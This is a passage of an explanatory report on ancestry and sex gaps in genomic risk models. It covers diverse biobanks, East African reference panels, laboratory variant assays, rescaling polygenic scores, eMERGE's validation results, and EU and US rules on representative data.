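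The relative gap that Das and Cui used has the same weakness. It divides the difference between the two groups' AUCs by the larger group's AUC. In this invented example, model B has the smaller relative gap although it is worse for both groups:

| | AUC in the larger group | AUC in the smaller group | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 14% |
| Model B | 0.62 | 0.58 | 6% |

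To detect levelling down, a tester has to compare each group's accuracy before and after the change. Economists call a change that helps at least one group and harms none a Pareto improvement. Some of these methods guarantee that accuracy for Europeans will not fall, while with others, whether it falls depends on the data.

| Approach | Effect on accuracy in Europeans |
|---|---|
| transPGS and other transfer learning | None, if developers keep the original European model |
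| GAUDI | None, because it makes a separate model for people of mixed ancestry |
| PRS-CSx | Can rise or fall, because European weights also change |
| Reweighting or resampling | Can fall, because both groups share a model |
| Alzheimer's score | Unknown compared with older scores, which had trained on some of the same Europeans |
| PhyloFrame | Reported to improve, as in other groups |
| Retrained TabPFN | Unknown, because the AUCs are for a mixed cohort |
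| Li and Cui's method | Unknown, because they tested only patients of African ancestry |

A small loss in one group can be acceptable if another group gains a lot, especially if sharing one model means a clinic doesn't have to assign patients to groups. The developer should then report both changes as numbers of cases found or missed. Levelling down is hard to justify if keeping the old model for Europeans would avoid the loss with few drawbacks.

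## Collecting the missing data

Developers need new data to learn how common a variant is in an unsampled population, because changing the model can't supply that information. The kind of data they need depends on how they will use it. They can train a polygenic score on GWAS results shared as a table of effect sizes, but testing the score requires individual people's genotypes and health records. Building a frequency database requires only genomes.

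### The main cohorts

All of Us is especially useful for testing because registered researchers can work with individual records for free. NIH (2026) announced in June that the All of Us data covered more than 747,000 participants, with 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 health records. NIH describes 86% of the participants as being from underrepresented communities, but it counts women, older adults and rural residents among these, so the figure does not measure ancestry. The announcement has no separate figures for ancestry or sex. In an earlier release that Dawood and colleagues analysed, 122,322 of 245,394 people (49.8%) were in non-European ancestry groups.

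The Million Veteran Program (MVP), run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is larger. It had enrolled 1,091,487 veterans by November 2025, according to *Inside the Million Veteran Program’s Growth and What It Means for VA* (2025). It is also a major source of African-ancestry data. *GWAS identifies genetic loci, lifestyle factors and circulating biomarkers*, a study of the lung disease sarcoidosis, used data from 121,655 African Americans in MVP and about 40,400 in All of Us. But outside researchers can usually get only summary results from MVP unless they join a VA-led project. They can train a score on these results but need another cohort to test it.

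Our Future Health, a British programme, has recruited more than 2.7 million volunteers, according to its *Programme design and recruitment*. About 755,000 have genetic data that researchers can use, and the June 2026 release added measures of their genetic similarity (*How access to new ancestry data will help to tackle disease*, 2026). Community recruitment began in deprived and ethnically diverse parts of England. Even so, Our Future Health reports that Black African people made up 1.0% of participants in the December 2025 release, compared with 2.0% of UK adults. For Pakistani people, the figures were 0.7% and 2.1%.

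The programme's size partly makes up for this. All Black groups together were 1.6% of participants. If their share is the same among people with genetic data, that group includes about 11,700 Black participants, of whom about 230 would have any given disease that affects 2% of people. Only about 170 cases are needed to distinguish a sensitivity of 70% in one group from 80% in a much larger European group. The programme's December 2026 release also includes 53 ready-made polygenic scores for 750,000 participants, according to *The UK’s largest and most diverse health research programme*.

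| Cohort | People | Ancestry or ethnicity | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Us | 747,000 with data available | About half non-European in an earlier release | No figure in the 2026 announcement |
| Million Veteran Program | 1,091,487 enrolled | 17–18% Black | 9–10% |
| Our Future Health | Over 2.7 million recruited | 10.1% from ethnic minorities, excluding White minorities | 57% |

African Americans have mostly West African ancestry, so American cohorts cannot represent all of Africa. The Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) network requires African researchers to lead its genetic studies. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* studied 110,000 people by combining MVP results with data from cohorts in Africa, including AWI-Gen, an H3Africa project. Researchers can apply for individual data from the cohorts in Africa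 and use it to test models as well as train them.

In Asia, BioBank Japan and the China Kadoorie Biobank, which recruited about 512,000 adults, can supply effect estimates for variants that are rare in Europe. The Mexico City Prospective Study, with about 150,000 adults, does the same for people with Indigenous American ancestry. The first draft of the Human Pangenome, published in 2023, contained the assembled genomes of only 47 people. The pangenome helps software read DNA that the standard reference lacks, but it can't be used to test a risk score because it has no health records.

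### Women of African ancestry in the Million Veteran Program

MVP participants are still overwhelmingly male. Slides by Muralidhar (2023) of the VA show that men made up 91% of the first 850,000 participants, and the American Stroke Association's *A million US veterans are enlisting for science, each other* (2023) reported at least 90%. The VA is now trying to recruit more women. But even if every veteran who joined after the first 850,000 had been a woman, men would have made up 71% of the cohort in November 2025.

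The imbalance is slightly smaller among Black participants. An archived VA factsheet appears to count 19,918 Black women, or about 14% of the Black veterans in Muralidhar's slides. According to *Mendelian randomization study highlights the role of hematological traits on Type-2 diabetes*, MVP's African-ancestry data on type 2 diabetes cover 46,603 men and 6,842 women. Those women are few for such a large study, but they outnumber UK Biobank's entire African group.

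Data from veterans include far fewer women than men with diseases of old age, because most older veterans are men. In *A Genome-wide Association Study of Alzheimer's Disease and Dementia*, the African-ancestry dementia cases were 4,941 men and 164 women. If a model found half of the cases in each sex, the margin of error for its sensitivity would be about 1.4 percentage points in men and 7.7 in women.

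When a variant's effect differs between the sexes, a score trained on mostly male data mainly reflects the effect in men. If an allele shifts a trait by 0.10 in men and 0.05 in women, a pooled GWAS with the sex ratio of the diabetes data would estimate about 0.094, nearly twice the correct value for women. Mostly male data will also include few cases of diseases that affect only women, such as ovarian cancer.

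The imbalance can also make a test hard to interpret. Researchers often use MVP weights to compute scores for other Black Americans, as *Polygenic and Polygene x Trauma Contributions to Alcohol Use and Problems* did. If such a score predicts poorly in Black women, the cause could be the shortage of women in the discovery sample rather than a shortage of African ancestry. Testing the score in Black men from the same cohort as the women would help distinguish these causes.

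### How 114 East African genomes helped patients

A small reference panel can be valuable if it comes from the right population. Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues (2026), in *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis*, studied 29,405 patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project. Tallman had already found a large excess of candidate variants in the project's East African patients, and the excess remained after adjustment for age, sex, family data and other factors. Hospital scientists had to review about 30 candidates for each one that explained an East African patient's disease, compared with 11 in the cohort as a whole.

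The researchers then reran the project's filtering software with allele frequencies from 33,724 people in a separate British COVID-19 study, only 114 of whom were in the East African group. The new frequencies removed 24.3% of the East African patients' candidates and 1.3% of the European patients'. Frequencies from gnomAD version 4.1, which has more than 800,000 people but no East African group, removed only about 6% of the East African candidates.

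One of the removed variants, in the gene *CHAMP1*, had been a candidate cause of a child's developmental disorder. It was absent from the first frequency database, and in gnomAD version 4 it was on at most 0.05% of chromosomes in any group. In the East African panel, it was on 5 of 228 chromosomes (2.2%), far too many for a variant that causes a severe childhood disease.

The filter kept all 5,262 variants that scientists had recorded as diagnostic. Only 32 of these came from East African patients, so the filter could still remove up to about 9% of diagnostic variants in that group.

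The paper supports a narrower claim than Genomics England's news item on the study, *More diverse genomic datasets could improve equity in rare conditions diagnoses*, which suggests that diverse data could make diagnoses "fairer and more accurate for everyone". A filter that only removes candidates saves scientists' time and spares families some uncertain results, but it can't find a diagnosis the software missed. Tallman and colleagues also found no significant difference between ancestry groups in the share of patients who received a diagnosis (p = 0.165). They warn against reading too much into this, because many diseases had few patients, and an earlier British study of developmental disorders found fewer diagnoses among patients of African ancestry.

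### Measuring variants in the laboratory

Researchers can also measure what a variant does without finding anyone who carries it. In deep mutational scanning, they make nearly every possible small change to a gene and put the altered versions into millions of cells, so that thousands of cells carry each one. They then let the cells grow, or sort them by how much of a protein they contain, and use DNA sequencing to count which versions remain. A typical score for a growth experiment is:

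score = log₂[(variant's share of cells after ÷ before) / (normal gene's share after ÷ before)]

If a variant's share falls from 0.10% to 0.02% while the normal gene's share stays the same, the score is log₂(0.2), or about −2.3. A low score suggests that the variant damages the gene. Experts calibrate the scores against variants with known effects, then use the scores as one line of evidence when classifying a variant. These experiments belong to a broader class called multiplexed assays of variant effect.

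A variant found only in East Africans is scored the same way as one found in Europeans. Dawood and colleagues tested whether this reduces the gap in variants of uncertain significance (VUS). Across 4,640 disease genes, people in non-European groups carried an average of 29.8 VUS, compared with 24.3 in the European group. The researchers then assessed VUS in the cancer genes *BRCA1*, *TP53* and *PTEN* using expert rules and assay results.

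| | Non-European groups | European group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 206,975 | 213,663 |
| Copies of VUS before | 604 | 480 |
| Reclassified as benign or likely benign | 459 | 319 |
| Reclassified as likely pathogenic | 5 | 16 |
| Still uncertain | 140 | 145 |
| Uncertain per 100,000 people, before and after | 292, then 68 | 225, then 68 |

The gap fell from 67 per 100,000 people to almost zero. The margin of error for the final gap is about 16 per 100,000, so it is very unlikely to be close to the original.

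The assays closed only part of the gap. The expert rules also use allele frequencies and computational predictions, and about 36% of the reclassified copies would have kept their new status without the assay results. By that figure, the other evidence alone would have reduced the gap to about 41 per 100,000, and the assays removed the rest. Frequency evidence was essential for 21.6% of reclassified copies in the European group but only 7.0% in the others, while assay results were essential about equally often in both.

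Three well-studied genes may not be typical. Dawood and colleagues list 694 disease genes suited to an assay that works only if cells need the gene to survive, and 394 priority genes for an assay that measures the amount of protein. Even if the two lists don't overlap, they cover less than a quarter of the 4,640 genes. Assays on cells in a dish may also miss effects that appear only in a particular organ. Calhoun, Dawood and colleagues note in *Combining multiplexed functional data to improve variant classification* that different assays of one gene sometimes measure different aspects of a variant's impact.

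Researchers can also test variant effect predictors against assay results, which provide labels that don't depend on ClinVar. Assay results can't replace diverse cohorts for polygenic scores, because those scores depend on the small effects that many common variants have on whole people.

### Whom to recruit next

Suppose a programme can sequence 100,000 more people worldwide. It could match each population's share of the world, recruit equal numbers from each group, or choose the people likely to add the most new genetic variation. The number of African participants would vary greatly:

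| Recruitment rule | African participants |
|---|---|
| World population shares | About 19,000 |
| Equal numbers from five continental groups | 20,000 |
| Equal numbers from Tallman and colleagues' eight groups, three of them African | 37,500 |
| Most new variants, if those three groups are each 30% more diverse than the other five | About 44,000 |

Allocating places by population size is easy to defend, but it leaves small populations with almost no data. A population of one million would get about 12 places. Twelve people have 24 copies of each autosome (non-sex chromosome), so there is a 29% chance that the sample would miss a variant found on 5% of the population's copies.

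Recruiting equal numbers from each population suits testing, because a test needs as many cases from a small population as from a large one. But each region's share of the places depends on how researchers define the groups. African participants get a fifth of the places if they are one of five groups, but three eighths if North, East and West Africans count as three of eight.

The last rule suits frequency databases. In a simple model of a population of constant size, a sample of n chromosomes leads to this expectation:

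new variants on the next chromosome ≈ θ/n

Here θ measures the population's genetic diversity. gnomAD has about 1.18 million non-Finnish European chromosomes and 75,000 in its African/African American group. Even if the two groups were equally diverse, the next chromosome from the African group would add about 16 times as many new variants as the next European one. The African group is more diverse, so the true ratio is probably higher. If each group's variants were found only in that group, a programme starting with no samples would find the most variants for a fixed number of participants by recruiting in proportion to θ, as in the table's last row.

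A sensible compromise is to set a minimum number of cases for each group that needs a test, then use the remaining places to add as much genetic diversity as possible. African populations would then make up a larger share of the dataset than of the world's population. This would also benefit people elsewhere, because African genomes make causal variants easier to identify.

### Keeping some people for testing

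When new data on a small group arrive, developers should hold some people out for testing, even though they will want to train on everyone, because a model should be tested on people it wasn't trained on. For example, if a new cohort includes 500 cases from the group, keeping 170 for testing leaves 330 for training. This makes the standard errors of the estimated effects about 23% larger than training on all 500 would, but without a test nobody would know whether the new data had helped.

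Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the rest, so every sample is used for both training and testing. It tests the training method well, but it can't reveal a problem that affects the whole cohort, such as the way one hospital records diagnoses. A separate cohort is better for finding such problems. Close relatives must stay in the same part, since they share long stretches of DNA.

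If every developer trains on an open dataset such as All of Us, it can no longer provide an independent test of their models. A programme could prevent this by withholding a random part of each ancestry and sex group, then running finished models on it and publishing the results. It should also keep those people's data out of the frequency databases and LD panels that the models use.

### Consent, benefits and control

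People may reasonably ask what they will get for their DNA and who will control it. *A call to action for an equitable global genomic system* (Mascalzoni, Niedbalski and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of seven initiatives. H3Africa has strong procedures for involving communities but only partial provisions for sharing benefits, and no binding enforcement. All of Us has community advisory boards and returns some results to participants. By June 2026 it had delivered more than 733,000 DNA results to over 277,000 people. gnomAD relies on the consent people gave to the original studies and has no arrangement for benefiting them individually.

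Individual consent may not be enough for Indigenous peoples, because a finding about some members of a community can affect the rest. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) therefore give communities a say in how researchers use data about them. The OCAP principles of First Nations in Canada assert ownership, control, access and possession. A community might approve each project, or refuse one after its members have given samples. Mascalzoni and colleagues warn that consultation is only for show if communities have no real influence over decisions.

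Communities can keep control of their data and still allow testing. With federated access, the data stay where they are, and the tester sends the model to them and receives only summary results. The tester should agree beforehand on how to report small groups. Genomics England, for instance, hides counts below five to protect privacy, so a summary may leave out the strata with the least data.

Practical barriers also matter, so the sites in *GREGoR*, an American rare-disease research programme, use remote consent, translated documents and travelling staff who take blood samples in rural areas.

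### US funding and data access in 2025 and 2026

The United States funds two of the largest sources of diverse data. One of them, All of Us, lost 72% of its funding between fiscal years 2023 and 2026 as money from the 21st Century Cures Act ran out, according to Friends of All of Us (2026), a group that lobbies for the programme. NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships* projects $122 million for 2027, nearly 80% below the 2023 level. The data released in June still grew by 114,000 participants, so the effect on the public dataset may come later. Friends of All of Us warns that new enrolment and contact with existing participants are at risk. Losing either would reduce the number of future cases available for testing. Healthcare Innovation's *With Funding Uncertain, All of Us Program Eyes Revisions, New Income Sources* reported that earlier cuts had already reduced enrolment and delayed a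 children's cohort.

MVP's position is less clear. VA officials said in November 2025 that they had not paused or reduced any part of the program for budget reasons, and FOVA, a coalition that supports VA research, describes the department's research funding as sustained in 2025 and 2026. The current short-term funding law runs only until December 11, 2026. KFF Health News' *A million veterans gave DNA for medical research* also reported that agreements to analyse the veterans' data on Energy Department computers remained unsigned and that some grants had lapsed.

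A stable total budget can hide such disruption, as Kim (2026) points out for NIH as a whole in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*. In April 2025 NIH also barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled-access databases, which limits who can check a model independently.

### What more genomes cannot fix

Collecting genomes will not close gaps caused by poverty, pollution or poor health care, as some researchers point out. The likely benefit of new genomes also differs between groups. In Alemu and colleagues' analysis, LD and allele frequency explained far less of the lost accuracy in South Asians than in people of African ancestry. More South Asian genomes could still improve the estimated effects, but they would not make living conditions more equal or diagnoses more accurate.

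A cohort that matches a country's ancestry mix can still differ from it in other ways. Our Future Health's participants are volunteers, and 52% have a degree. The programme plans to publish weights that adjust results to the national population. The weights can correct for characteristics the programme measures, but not for unmeasured differences between volunteers and everyone else.

The objection is weaker as an argument against collecting diverse data at all. Without data from enough people in a group, researchers can't tell whether a score fails for that group because of its markers or because of people's living conditions. With cohorts that record income, housing and medical care alongside DNA, researchers can compare people of similar ancestry in different circumstances. This matters because prediction errors also vary with deprivation.

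Access to health care can also affect who enters the data. Every patient in Tallman and colleagues' study had a doctor who suspected a genetic disease and referred them for sequencing. Better reference data can shorten the list of candidates for those patients, but people without a referral first need access to a doctor.

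## Deciding whether a model may be used for a group

A clinic that adopts a polygenic score has to set a cut-off for "high risk" and decide which patients will receive a result. A cut-off that suits one ancestry group can flag far too many or too few people in another. Correcting the cut-off doesn't make the score more accurate, so the clinic also needs to decide what to do about groups for which the score performs poorly or hasn't been tested.

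### One cut-off for different averages

A polygenic score that omits some causal variants can have different averages in two populations with the same average genetic risk. Suppose two variants affect a trait, and each copy of a trait-raising allele adds 0.1. The two alleles have frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 in population 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 in population 2, so the average genetic contribution is 2 × 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.20 in both. If a GWAS in population 1 detected only the first variant, the average score would be 0.16 in population 1 and 0.04 in population 2.

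*Admixture-informed polygenic risk reporting using the ePRS framework* (Huang, Kurniansyah and colleagues, 2026) found such differences in real scores. Black participants in All of Us were overrepresented among people with low raw scores for coronary artery disease, so a single cut-off would flag few of them. In TOPMed, a US programme that sequenced the genomes of people in heart, lung and sleep studies, African Americans had higher average scores for body mass index and lower average scores for LDL cholesterol than other groups.

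In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have a disease. Within each group, the scores of healthy people and of cases each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy people average 0 and cases 0.8. In group B, healthy people average 0.6 and cases 0.9. A clinic that flags everyone who scores above 1.5 will flag 843 people in group A and 1,931 in group B, although the disease is equally common in both.

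### Why a difference in averages is not a genetic difference

A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean that a population has a higher genetic risk, as Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*. A population can have more trait-raising alleles than another at some positions and fewer at others, so the differences can cancel out. When the researchers simulated two populations for 1,000 generations after a split, the amount of genetic variance due to allele frequency differences was unrelated to the gap between the populations' average genetic values.

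In principle, a score that included every causal variant with its correct effect would reveal a real difference, but existing scores leave out many variants and may include environmental effects.

Comparing disease rates with ancestry doesn't solve the problem either, because ancestry is correlated with living conditions. Kleman and colleagues cite a study of African Americans in which 30 diseases were significantly correlated with genetic similarity to African populations. For 28 of them, greater similarity went with more diagnoses. This pattern is hard to explain by genes, because we wouldn't expect evolution to raise the risk of nearly every disease in one population. Racism, poverty and poor access to health care are more plausible causes.

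Some average differences between groups are genetic, however. Skin pigmentation is the clearest example, and variants with large effects also contribute to differences in neutrophil counts, prostate cancer and end-stage kidney disease. Average polygenic scores can't show which other trait differences are genetic.

### Rescaling scores by ancestry

The usual remedy is to compare each person's score with the scores expected for someone of similar ancestry. The eMERGE Network, a US research consortium, uses this method in a study that will return genetic risk results to 25,000 adults and children. Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues (2024), in *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores*, give the formulas:

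rescaled score = (raw score − μ) / σ

μ = α₀ + Σ αᵢ × PCᵢ

σ² = exp(β₀ + Σ βᵢ × PCᵢ)

Here PCᵢ is the person's position on principal component axis i, so the expected average μ and standard deviation σ change gradually with ancestry. The network estimated the α and β values from some All of Us participants and checked them in others, using 13,475 people in total. It balanced both samples by ancestry, and both included many people of mixed ancestry.

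An earlier version of the method adjusted only the average score. This is not enough if scores are more spread out in some groups than in others, as eMERGE found for high cholesterol. With only the average adjusted, a cut-off meant to flag the top 5% of people would flag about 10% of a group whose standard deviation is 30% larger than assumed, and about 1% of a group whose standard deviation is 30% smaller.

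Laboratories can do this with the PGS Catalog Calculator, which computes published scores and rescales them, as described in *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2024* (Thakur, Brooksbank and colleagues, 2024). Users can compare a person's score with scores from the most similar population in a reference panel, or use principal components to adjust either the average score alone or both the average and the spread. The panels come from the 1000 Genomes Project and the Human Genome Diversity Project, so the adjustment is less certain for people whose ancestry those projects sampled poorly.

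Huang and colleagues' expected-score method replaces the principal components with the proportions of a person's genome that resemble each reference population:

expected score = Σₖ πₖ × (Σⱼ 2 × wⱼ × fⱼₖ)

The proportion of a person's ancestry from population k is πₖ, the weight of variant j is wⱼ, and the variant's allele frequency in that population is fⱼₖ. Suppose the expected score is 0.40 for the African reference population and 1.00 for the European one. Someone with 75% African and 25% European ancestry has an expected score of 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.55. If their actual score is 0.85, it is 0.30 above the expected score. With a standard deviation of 0.25, this puts them at about the 88th percentile for people with the same mix of ancestry.

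A more detailed version uses the ancestry of the segment around each variant. It can be more precise, but it takes more computing and did worse than the simpler version in some simulations. Both versions require choosing reference populations. The basic formula for the standard deviation assumes the variants are independent, which is false for scores with hundreds of thousands of linked markers. For those scores, Huang and colleagues estimate the standard deviation from data instead.

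They also suggest that the expected score can help reveal undiscovered variants. African Americans with a higher expected score for heart failure were more likely to have the disease. But that score's correlation with the proportion of African ancestry was above 0.99, so the association could also come from the social conditions that Kleman and colleagues warn about.

### Equal numbers flagged, unequal accuracy

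In the example with two groups, rescaling brings the number of people flagged in group B almost exactly into line with group A:

| | Group A | Group B, raw scores | Group B, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 843 | 1,931 | 837 |
| Cases among them | 242 | 274 | 132 |
| Healthy people among them | 601 | 1,657 | 705 |
| Sensitivity | 24% | 27% | 13% |
| Precision | 29% | 14% | 16% |

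Rescaling prevents false alarms for 952 healthy people in group B, but the score now finds only 13% of the cases there, compared with 24% in group A. The AUC in group B stays at 0.58 because rescaling doesn't change the ranking within the group. In a group of mixed ancestry, rescaling can change the ranking because people have different expected scores, but it adds no information about missing variants or their effects.

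Huang and colleagues found that, after adjustment, the LDL cholesterol score's estimated effect was still about 40% smaller in Asian Americans than in other groups, although the Asian American sample was small. For most traits, the estimated effect was smallest in African Americans.

Rescaling can also remove a real difference. When Kleman and colleagues applied a standard method to a skin pigmentation score, all the differences between continental groups disappeared. For a disease, one solution is to keep variants with large effects out of the rescaled score and account for them separately.

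### How eMERGE chose its ten scores

The network considered scores for 23 conditions and dropped 13. It dropped glaucoma, rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease because diverse data for validation was limited, and colorectal cancer because the score was not ready for every ancestry group. Some of its other reasons had little to do with ancestry, such as the lack of a reliable way to identify patients from health records. For chronic kidney disease, it added high-risk genotypes of the gene *APOL1*, which improve prediction in people of African ancestry.

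A score passed validation if its odds ratio was statistically significant in at least two of four groups. The table compares the odds of disease in people above and below each score's cut-off, with 95% intervals. It leaves out obesity, the tenth condition, because another consortium planned to publish those results.

| Condition | European | African American | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
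| Asthma | 1.95 (1.43–2.65) | 1.83 (1.24–2.70) | 3.12 (1.32–7.44) | No data |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2.32 (2.07–2.61) | 2.19 (1.38–3.38) | 2.27 (1.09–4.50) | No data |
| Breast cancer | 2.47 (2.20–2.77) | 1.61 (1.38–1.87) | 2.05 (1.10–3.83) | 2.22 (1.99–2.47) |
| Chronic kidney disease | 3.60 (3.11–4.17) | 2.66 (2.01–3.51) | 4.93 (2.46–9.89) | 3.81 (1.91–7.59) |
| Coronary heart disease | 2.30 (2.07–2.56) | 1.68 (1.39–2.03) | 2.16 (1.47–3.19) | No data |
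| High cholesterol | 4.16 (2.59–6.44) | 3.16 (1.92–5.01) | 4.02 (2.72–5.83) | 3.75 (3.15–4.42) |
| Prostate cancer | 3.67 (3.57–3.76) | 2.95 (2.60–3.30) | No data | No data |
| Type 1 diabetes | 12.97 (7.29–20.40) | 20.45 (10.77–38.83) | No data | No data |
| Type 2 diabetes | 4.21 (3.66–4.84) | 2.55 (2.09–3.11) | 6.87 (3.11–15.15) | 4.58 (4.00–5.23) |

Every score in the table passed in African Americans, but the odds ratio was lower than in Europeans for eight of the nine conditions. For breast cancer, coronary heart disease, prostate cancer and type 2 diabetes, the two intervals don't overlap. If 10% of women below the cut-off develop breast cancer, the odds ratios imply that the risk above it is about 22% for European women and 15% for African American women, although both groups receive the same "high risk" result.

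There was the least evidence for Asians, who had no result for five of the nine conditions. The category also combined people of South, East and Southeast Asian descent, whose results may differ. There was no separate category for Middle Eastern people or for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Except for breast and prostate cancer, the odds ratios combine women and men, although other researchers have found that scores for coronary artery disease predict better in men.

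Among the first 2,500 participants, 581 (23%) had a high score for at least one condition, and the number flagged for each condition was largely as expected. This confirms that the rescaling worked as designed, but researchers will have to follow the participants' health to learn whether the flags were accurate.

### Withhold, report or keep testing

When a large enough test shows that a score hardly does better than chance in a group, a clinic should withhold it from that group. A "high risk" result would lead to needless scans, and a "not high risk" result might persuade someone to skip a useful one. But a score that works less well in one group can still help its members. In group B, choosing 837 people at random for extra scans would find about 84 cases, while the rescaled score finds 132. Without the score, the clinic would miss all 132 unless it found them another way, such as through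 family history.

Withholding a score from everyone treats all groups the same, but people in the groups where it works lose the benefit, and no other group gains unless the delay leads to a better score. Withholding it only from untested groups denies them any benefit it might have, and these groups are often untested because researchers failed to include them. But offering them the score exposes them to errors that nobody has measured.

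Another option is to report the result with the uncertainty for the patient's group. With the same 10% baseline, the breast cancer odds ratios imply a risk of 20–24% for European women with a high score and 11–30% for Hispanic women. The wide range doesn't matter if a doctor would recommend the same scan at 11% and at 30%. It matters a great deal for a decision about preventive surgery, which should not be based on the score alone.

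The eMERGE network decided against ancestry-specific risk estimates. Patients would have to report their ancestry, which they may not know accurately, and laboratories would need several versions of each report. Such estimates also don't suit people of mixed ancestry. These are real difficulties, but giving everyone the same estimate hides known differences in accuracy. Laboratories could at least state in which groups researchers have tested the score and how the results differed. For asthma in Asian patients, eMERGE had no estimate to report, not even an imprecise one.

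A clinic can also use a score, with the patient's consent, while collecting the missing evidence. This can benefit people now, but it can eventually answer the question only if enough people from the group take part. About 5% of eMERGE's first participants identified as Asian. At that rate, the full study would include about 1,240 Asian participants and only about 25 cases of a disease that affects 2% of them. The study's main outcome is the number of new healthcare actions, such as referrals, within six months of a result. That can show whether doctors respond to the scores, but not whether patients live longer.

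Telling participants their results can also distort the evaluation of the score. People with a "high risk" result may have more scans, so doctors will find more disease in them and the score will look more accurate. To avoid this, researchers could give everyone the same follow-up tests or delay the results for a randomly chosen part of the group. They should also decide in advance what finding would make them stop using the score.

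If a score is weaker in the patient's group but still useful, it is usually better to report it with its test results for that group than to withhold it. The case for using an untested score is strongest when a false alarm leads only to a cheap, safe check and the patient will receive standard care whatever the result. If a result could lead to surgery or replace a routine scan, the clinic should wait for evidence.

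### What a report should contain

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models, asks researchers to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. The STANDING Together recommendations cover the datasets behind health AI. They ask for a description of who is in the data, who is missing and what this could mean for the groups affected. For a genomic model, a useful report would include:

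- The number of people and cases in each combination of ancestry and sex, in both the training and test data
- How the researchers assigned ancestry and sex, and whom they excluded
- Sensitivity, precision and calibration in each stratum at the cut-off that doctors will use
- The rescaling method and its reference panel, with the share of people flagged before and after
- The strata that were too small to test, and whether patients in them will receive results

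Technical checks should be reported under their own heading. In 70 reference samples, eMERGE's scores from genotyping arrays had correlations of 93% or more with scores from whole-genome sequencing. This shows that the laboratory can calculate the scores correctly, but not whether they predict disease.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data. The article sets no minimum number of people per group and does not require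 equal accuracy across groups.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review includes medical devices in the second category, so the later date applies to a genomic model that counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device.

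*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the dates, also lets a company keep selling a model it put on the market before the rules apply, without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The regulation also requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 10, need not apply in full.

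The same regulation moved the rules on sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Developers may process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. Hospitals that use a model may do the same under the same conditions, but Article 4a does not require them to test it. Developers and hospitals may not pass the data to other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These limits protect patients but make it harder for outsiders to repeat a test.

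### US diversity guidance

The US rules concern who takes part in clinical trials. A December 2022 law requires makers of drugs and devices to submit diversity action plans for their main trials. Schneider (2024) reports in *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance* that the plans must include enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the requirement covers trials that begin enrolling 180 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its final guidance.

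That guidance was not final in July 2026. In September, the page for the FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) still had the labels "Draft" and "Not for implementation". According to a notice on the page, a court ordered the government to restore the website to its version of January 29, 2025, so the labels alone are weak evidence of the current position.

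The FDA's *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025) is a separate, final document. It recommends ways to recruit representative participants for trials of drugs and biological products, but the law firm King & Spalding notes that it does not require diversity action plans. Neither document sets a standard for testing a polygenic score on existing biobank data.
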